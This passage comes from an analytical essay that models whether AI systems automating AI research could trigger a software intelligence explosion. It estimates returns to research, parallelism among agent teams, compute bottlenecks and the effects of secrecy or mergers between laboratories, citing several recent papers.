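The last row uses the time teams took to pass 30% of pandoc's tests, which was 90 minutes for 8 agents, 60 for 32 and 30 for 128. If Zhan and colleagues recorded scores only every half-hour, the true λ could be as low as 0.25 or well above 0.4.

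Park's games fit this pattern if we assume that separate agents have a λ of about 0.2, the value the TopCoder calculation suggested for searchers who work separately and keep only the best result. Then 33 separate agents would be twice as fast as one. Five communicating agents that match them would have a λ of 0.43, and three that match 13 separate agents would have a λ of 0.47. This is only an illustration, because it treats equal success rates as equal speeds.

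These estimates suggest that communication can roughly double λ, from about 0.2 to between 0.4 and 0.5, for small teams on tasks with good feedback. The higher values are close to the 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish, whose developers also build on each other's work. But λ has no clear meaning for separate agents on problems they never solved, even with extra time, such as beating the human record for the digit classifier.

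A small difference in λ has a large effect in larger groups. Going from 10 agents to 10,000 would make progress 4 times as fast with a λ of 0.2, 16 times with 0.4 and 32 times with 0.5. We can't tell from the experiments which of these to expect, or whether λ stays constant over such a range. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of AI research agents, uses a formula in which performance depends on the product of the logarithms of the number of agents and the time. Under this formula, each doubling of the number of agents saves a smaller share of the time than the one before. The researchers chose it partly because it has diminishing returns, so a good fit would be only weak evidence that the savings decline.

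The main reason to expect a lower λ in large groups is that the agents are copies. In Park's model, five agents who copy each other so closely that they act like two searchers need five days for the ten steps, which gives a λ of 0.43 instead of the 1 expected with full independence. If a model can produce only a limited number of ideas for a problem, extra copies eventually add almost nothing and λ falls towards zero. Five agents may never exhaust those ideas, but 10,000 could do so in the first hour. Using different models, roles and starting points would raise the limit, but nobody has measured by how much in groups this large.

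Reading each other's work also takes more time as a group grows. If the messages in OpenAI's run averaged 100 tokens, all 2.7 million would come to 270 million tokens, about twenty times what each of 10,000 agents wrote on average. Most agents could have read only a small part of them. A shared log works for five agents, but a much larger group needs a system for deciding who needs to know what.

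Better models and tools may keep λ from falling. In his Epoch AI essay, Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example of technology that lets a project use more computing at once. Zarov's results suggest that agents can learn to use such tools. The company structure raised the trained model's scores on 12 of 16 benchmarks, but lowered the scores of two other models on 12 of 16 each. During training, the share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. A λ measured on today's agents may therefore be too low for later ones.

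Finally, nearly all the tasks were short and had automatic scores. Park's longest runs lasted four days, and an agent could test a packing program in minutes. Research on large AI models often lacks such quick tests. *ENPIRE* (2026), in which teams of agents train robots and share their code, found that teams with more pairs of agents and robots reached a reliable method sooner, although no agent kept its robot or its chips busy all the time. When a score takes weeks to arrive, agents that copy a colleague's change before then are guessing, as the agents in the flag game were.

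## What this implies for an intelligence explosion

In every case so far, somebody outside the algorithm decided how much research effort it got. Companies hired engineers, volunteers lent their computers, and experimenters chose how many agents to run. If AI systems did all the research on AI software, the effort would depend on the software itself. When a better algorithm halves the computation that an AI researcher needs, its owner can run twice as many of them on the same chips. Research effort R then rises in proportion to A, the quality of the algorithms, and the growth model becomes

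growth rate of A = c × A^λ × A^(−β) = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant that depends on the number of chips. If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. This is a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress continues but keeps slowing down. At exactly 1 the growth rate stays constant.

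The table shows one case on each side of the threshold. Both cases assume that efficiency is doubling every six months when AI takes over the research, which is the pace Forethought estimated in 2025.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth rate after A has risen tenfold | 26% higher | 21% lower |
| Time for the first tenfold gain | 17.8 months | 22.4 months |
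| Time for the second | 14.1 months | 28.2 months |
| Time for the third | 11.2 months | 35.5 months |

With an r of 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about seven years. No real process does that, and r has to fall eventually as the software approaches the best that the chips can do. The formula is useful only for the years before r falls.

Whether r is slightly above or slightly below the threshold hardly matters at first. The first tenfold gain comes less than five months earlier with an r of 1.2 than with an r of 0.8. The size of the workforce on the first day matters much more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers, with a tenfold margin of error either way. The estimate divides the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000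 that models used on research tasks lasting up to a working day. The group behind the paper includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

If a company now has 2,000 researchers, 20 million would be a 10,000-fold increase. This would make progress 40 times as fast with a λ of 0.4, and about 6 times as fast with a λ of 0.2. To reach 20 million, the company would have to take every chip away from its customers, and the estimate assumes that an expert AI researcher costs no more to run than today's models. Forethought guessed at a much smaller jump, to a doubling time of a month or two.

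### Estimates of r for AI software

The Forethought report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example of the threshold. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second and third doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the workforce becomes infinite in the eighth month. Tripling the papers needed for each doubling corresponds to an r of about 0.6, and raising them by half corresponds to about 1.7.

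Eth and Davidson estimated the real value from the same data on image recognition, chess and other software that others have used, where most central estimates are a little above 1. They thought the true figure could be up to twice as high because the data leave out gains made after a model's main training, such as better tools and faster thinking. Counting new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, could double it again, giving a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because an explosion driven by software alone would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips. They concluded that an explosion was fairly likely but that nobody could be confident either way. Both adjustments are rough judgements, and the threshold is in the middle of the final range.

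Software could improve quickly even if its progress is slowing down. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the software starts by doubling in a month and r is 0.7, it would improve about 30-fold in the following year. If r is 3, the next doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These figures assume a λ of 1, meaning no duplicated work. Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β, which for a given r shrinks along with λ. With an r of 3, each doubling would take 83% as long as the last if λ is 0.4, compared with 63% if λ is 1.

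Forecasters therefore need a value for λ, and most take one from earlier work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses 3/4, the value that Bloom and colleagues used for the whole economy. With this value, 100 times the research effort makes progress about 30 times as fast. The paper suggests that λ could be closer to 1 for AI. Human research takes in less able people as it expands, which by one estimate accounts for about half of the apparent duplication, while extra copies of a model are as able as the first. But copies also tend to have the same ideas, and the experiments on agent teams gave a λ of 0.2 to 0.5, so 3/4 looks high for AI agents too.

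The most alarming published forecast depends heavily on the choice of λ. Chan and colleagues averaged estimates for three fields of AI from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

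A λ of 1.40 implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Nothing in the experiments with agents or contestants supports that, and the data behind the figure hardly constrain λ. If we keep their r of about 1.4 but use a λ of 0.4, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last. The tenfold speed-up then takes about four and a half years and requires software to become nearly a billion times as efficient, compared with a few hundred times in their version. Software might reach its limits long before that. This calculation, like theirs, leaves out any sudden jump in the workforce when AI takes over the research.

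Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure r as the estimates from OpenAI's spending do, by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They count chips for running AI researchers as research effort, along with researchers and chips for experiments. They assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which gives an r of 1.

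An r of 1 is enough for progress to sustain itself only if research effort grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with Epoch AI's capability index. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and the company's models had improved by 16 points since its first coding agent, which works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI progress was not yet accelerating on its own, but that the gain per point was probably rising.

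By October, Anthropic's staff guessed that the gain was 12-fold. Over the same 16 points, that would be about 16% per point, which is right at the threshold. But the newer model probably scored higher than the one in the earlier calculation, and such guesses are very weak evidence.

An acceleration could also stop early if AI systems improved only part of the work. Suppose, in an example based on the formula that Cunningham and colleagues use, that two necessary processes each take half of the computation. If AI makes one of them need almost no computation, the total only halves, and further progress depends on the process that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains in work that agents can check with few resources, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in work like designing new kinds of models.

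Most estimates of r also measure how cheaply companies can train models, while the basic argument needs models that are cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats gains in running efficiency as the equivalent of population growth in models of the wider economy. If AI models became smarter but no cheaper to run, the number of AI researchers would stay fixed, which can't sustain exponential growth in a growth model where ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues avoid this by counting a smarter model as proportionally more researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. The assumption could also be too cautious, since one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

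### Chips for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. If the number of chips is fixed, a company with millions of AI researchers might end up with a long queue of experiments and little extra progress. Economists describe how two inputs combine with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are interchangeable when ρ is 1, and each can become a bottleneck for the other when ρ is below 0.

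Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and F never exceeds γ^(1/ρ). With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32.

| Research labour | Speed with ρ = 0 | Speed with ρ = −0.2 | Speed with ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 4.9 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 24 times | 5.6 times |
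| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 times | 5.7 times |

Ideas would keep getting harder to find after progress reached its maximum speed. With a cap of 32 and a β of 0.5, the growth rate would fall back to its starting value by the time the software was about 1,000 times as efficient. The cap is much lower if speed also depends on λ. With a λ of 0.4, 32 times the effective effort makes progress only 4 times as fast.

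Estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. An essay from Epoch AI used −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon fizzle. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gave several reasons to expect a value closer to zero in AI research:

- Factory data cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to machines, while an explosion would involve changes of many thousandfold.
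- Over longer periods, companies reorganise to make use of whatever they have most of, and bottlenecks weaken. Fast AI workers might do this in days.
- The factory figures describe more workers, not cleverer ones. Eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee, and their median guess was six times.
- When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips.

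The last point is the most important, because it means that the supply of experiments isn't really fixed. A sceptic could object that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and so grow as fast as the models do. Davidson replied that such experiments had probably become scarcer over the previous ten years, because companies scaled up their largest training runs faster than their stock of chips, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed.

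A commenter added that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100 million-fold in 13 years, and research labour perhaps 1,000-fold or 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, only the scarcer one would be worth buying by now, but companies still compete for both researchers and chips. Davidson found this a convincing objection to the simple formula, but less convincing against a version that counts only experiments near the size of the largest models. He thought ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0, a range in which limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion. He gave a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone would raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

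Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how replaceable compute is. In their model, the condition for an explosion depends on the answer:

| Compute and labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easily replace each other (ρ above 0) | r above 1 |
| In between (ρ = 0) | r above 1/(1 − γ) |
| Bottleneck each other (ρ below 0) | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

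The estimates use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that compute can easily replace researchers, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (anything above 1 counts as easy). The result changed when the estimate used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. Each of these experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, yet the companies still spent a growing share on them. The elasticity was then −0.10, which is impossible in the model but not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

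The data aren't enough to determine which version is right, because nobody publishes how much compute each company uses for research. Whitfill and Wu therefore assume it was a third of training compute for every company and year. This fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true share changed. The share may well have changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

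The middle row of the table is the most useful for interpreting published figures. If computers account for two-thirds of research spending, γ is about 2/3, and r has to exceed 3. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes the equivalent adjustment by cutting r by two-thirds when the number of chips stops growing. The estimates from OpenAI's spending then fall from 0.96, 1.6 and 2.0 to about 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, all below the threshold of 1. They keep their original values if the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as the software improves. An r of 2 therefore implies a rapid explosion only if small experiments are a good guide to large models; otherwise, progress fizzles out.

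Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure how labour and compute affect progress by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of each. AI agents would cost less than human researchers in such a test. Companies could also ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both, which would be cheaper still.

### Limits on dividing the work

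Chips aside, Trammell objects that today's tools for dividing and combining work limit how much effort a field can use. In his model, effective effort is the smaller of the available research effort and this limit, so an explosion depends on how fast better tools raise the limit.

His three cases can be illustrated with λ and β both at 0.5. Suppose a tenfold gain in A raises research effort 100-fold, because it allows ten times as many AI researchers and each does ten times as much work.

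- If the ceiling rises at least 100-fold, it never gets in the way. Progress becomes 3.2 times as fast, as in the standard model.
- If it rises 30-fold, faster than the technology but more slowly than the effort, progress becomes 1.7 times as fast. An explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it rises only tenfold, the extra effort just offsets the harder ideas. Growth stays exponential, perhaps at a higher rate than before automation, but does not accelerate.

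In this model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell thinks tools improved fast enough in the past that a shortage of researchers usually limited progress, so historical data provide little evidence about how the ceiling behaves when researchers suddenly become plentiful.

The form of the equation matters greatly at that scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse considered a version, credited to Trammell, in which speed rises with the logarithm of research effort. They scaled it so that a small increase in effort has the same effect as with a constant λ of 3/4. Ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times as fast in the logarithmic version and about 180,000 times as fast with the constant λ. The two versions are nearly indistinguishable in historical data, where effort grew by a few per cent a year.

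Progress is partly limited by steps that have to happen in order. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and more chips can't always shorten it, because many of the computations depend on earlier ones. Eth and Davidson argue that companies could use efficiency gains to shorten training. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Companies could also keep improving an existing model without training a new one. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. However, each shortcut gives up some of the gain in ability.

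The rest of the limit comes from coordination. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the limit when AI systems replace people, because AI systems are easier to coordinate. After that, raising it further is a research problem like any other. The largest controlled experiment on agent teams fits this so far. Gains continued up to 1,024 agents but shrank with each doubling, and a company with millions of agents would be far beyond anything tested.

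### Estimates made while compute was growing

Almost every estimate of r comes from years of growing compute, so some of the progress that the formulas attribute to researchers may have come from extra chips. That would make the estimates too high for a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this in the supplement to their paper and point to the Transformer, whose advantage over older designs depends on large training runs.

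Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of the problem:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. With T at 100, improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving them from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. If AI progress worked like this, automated researchers could produce a great store of better algorithms that no one had the chips to benefit from.

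Eth and Davidson raise a milder version, in which each increase in compute let researchers try methods at a new scale, where easy discoveries remained. With a fixed number of chips, these discoveries would run out, and β would be higher than the historical figures suggest.

Other errors, such as leaving out gains made after a model's main training, have the opposite effect. Chan and colleagues add that AI researchers might find methods that need less compute. Human researchers had little reason to look for those while chips were getting cheaper.

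The past two years are only a partial test. Models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme formula. But the companies' total stock of chips kept growing, and most of those chips were used for experiments. The NanoGPT speedrun kept its hardware fixed, and its entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds, but they worked on one small model and drew on outside research done with plenty of chips. I think the bias is real, though nobody has good evidence of its size.

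### What AI copies can share

The experiments with contestants and agents suggest that sharing affects λ, and therefore which side of the threshold r falls on. Separate agents had a λ of about 0.2, and communicating teams had 0.4 to 0.5. With Stockfish's β of 0.48, r is about 0.4 for separate agents and 1.04 for the best teams. These values of r are only illustrative, since the β comes from chess and the λ from small teams on short tasks, but they show that how a company organises its agents could matter as much as how many it runs.

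AI systems that do research have some large advantages in sharing what they learn over human researchers, who have to write papers and hold meetings. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that an owner can copy an AI system together with everything in its memory. One agent that has spent a week understanding a problem can become a hundred that understand it. Identical systems can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their weights. Some lessons may still be hard to pass on, because a system that only sees a record of another's actions can't always tell which action caused which result.

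Trammell notes that people leave leading laboratories to start competitors, whereas AI models presumably won't, and that some economic models imply this difference would speed up technological development tremendously. A company that keeps what it learns has more reason to pay for research. But departing staff are one of the main ways that methods spread through the industry, so the same change would also reduce spillover.

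The main disadvantage is that copies think alike, and instant sharing makes this worse. Trammell calls this similarity a severe limitation today but expects it to weaken, because developers can retrain a neural network far more freely than anyone can change a human mind. They could give each group of agents different training and experience, creating a more varied team than people could form. Genewein and colleagues say the outcome could be a vast collective of near-identical agents that constantly pool their knowledge, or a mix of very different specialists that compete as if in a market. Evidence from agent teams favours something in between, where agents have different models or roles and wait before copying the leader.

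### Secrecy and merger between laboratories

Nobody has measured how openness between laboratories would affect the speed of an explosion, but the growth model gives a rough estimate. Suppose three equally strong laboratories share nothing, repeat each other's work, and then merge. The merged laboratory has three times the researchers and three times the chips, so it progresses 3^λ times as fast.

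| λ | Speed of three merged laboratories, compared with one |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| 0.4 | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times |

The gain from merging the laboratories is modest next to the other uncertainties. A merger would also leave r unchanged, so it would make an explosion happen sooner but would not cause one that would otherwise not happen. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the laboratories already learn from each other's staff, papers and released models. Full publication would have a similar effect to a merger, except that the laboratories could not combine their chips for one large training run.

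Merging laboratories could help more than the table suggests if chips are the bottleneck. Three separate laboratories might each run the same failed experiment, whereas a merged laboratory would run it once and could use the compute it saved for other experiments.

Separate laboratories preserve a variety of approaches. Their models have different training and probably different blind spots, whereas a merged company would be tempted to use its best model for everything. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, got its neural network from the separate community of shogi programmers. A merged laboratory could keep rival teams with different models and let them share findings occasionally, but its managers would have to keep funding approaches that were performing worse.

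Competition also affects effort. The strongest programmers at TopCoder worked harder when more rivals arrived, and companies spend heavily on chips partly because they fear falling behind. A single laboratory with no close rival could stop to test its models without falling behind. So a merger would allow the industry to move faster, but the merged company might choose to go more slowly. Which effect would be larger depends on who controlled the company, which the model doesn't cover.

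Secrecy inside a laboratory could slow progress more than secrecy between laboratories. A company that fears theft may split its agents into sealed groups that can't read each other's work. This lowers λ, and the effect compounds when R grows with A. There is still a strong case for security, because stealing a model's weights gives the thief the entire research staff, which stealing a paper never did.

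Automating research would probably make secrets easier to keep from rivals, because fewer people would know them. It would also make each month of a lead represent more progress. The leading companies' released models have been about four months apart. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Rivals could catch up quickly only by copying the leader's methods or its models' answers, and the leader might choose not to release its models at all.

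Companies can report how fast their research is progressing without disclosing their methods. Chan and colleagues want governments and outside auditors to receive standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how quickly efficiency is improving, and how spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers. These figures are needed to estimate r, and keeping the reports confidential would address Anthropic's worry about giving rivals a roadmap. Eth and Davidson add that companies might find it easier to hold back if each could be sure that no other was about to pull far ahead.
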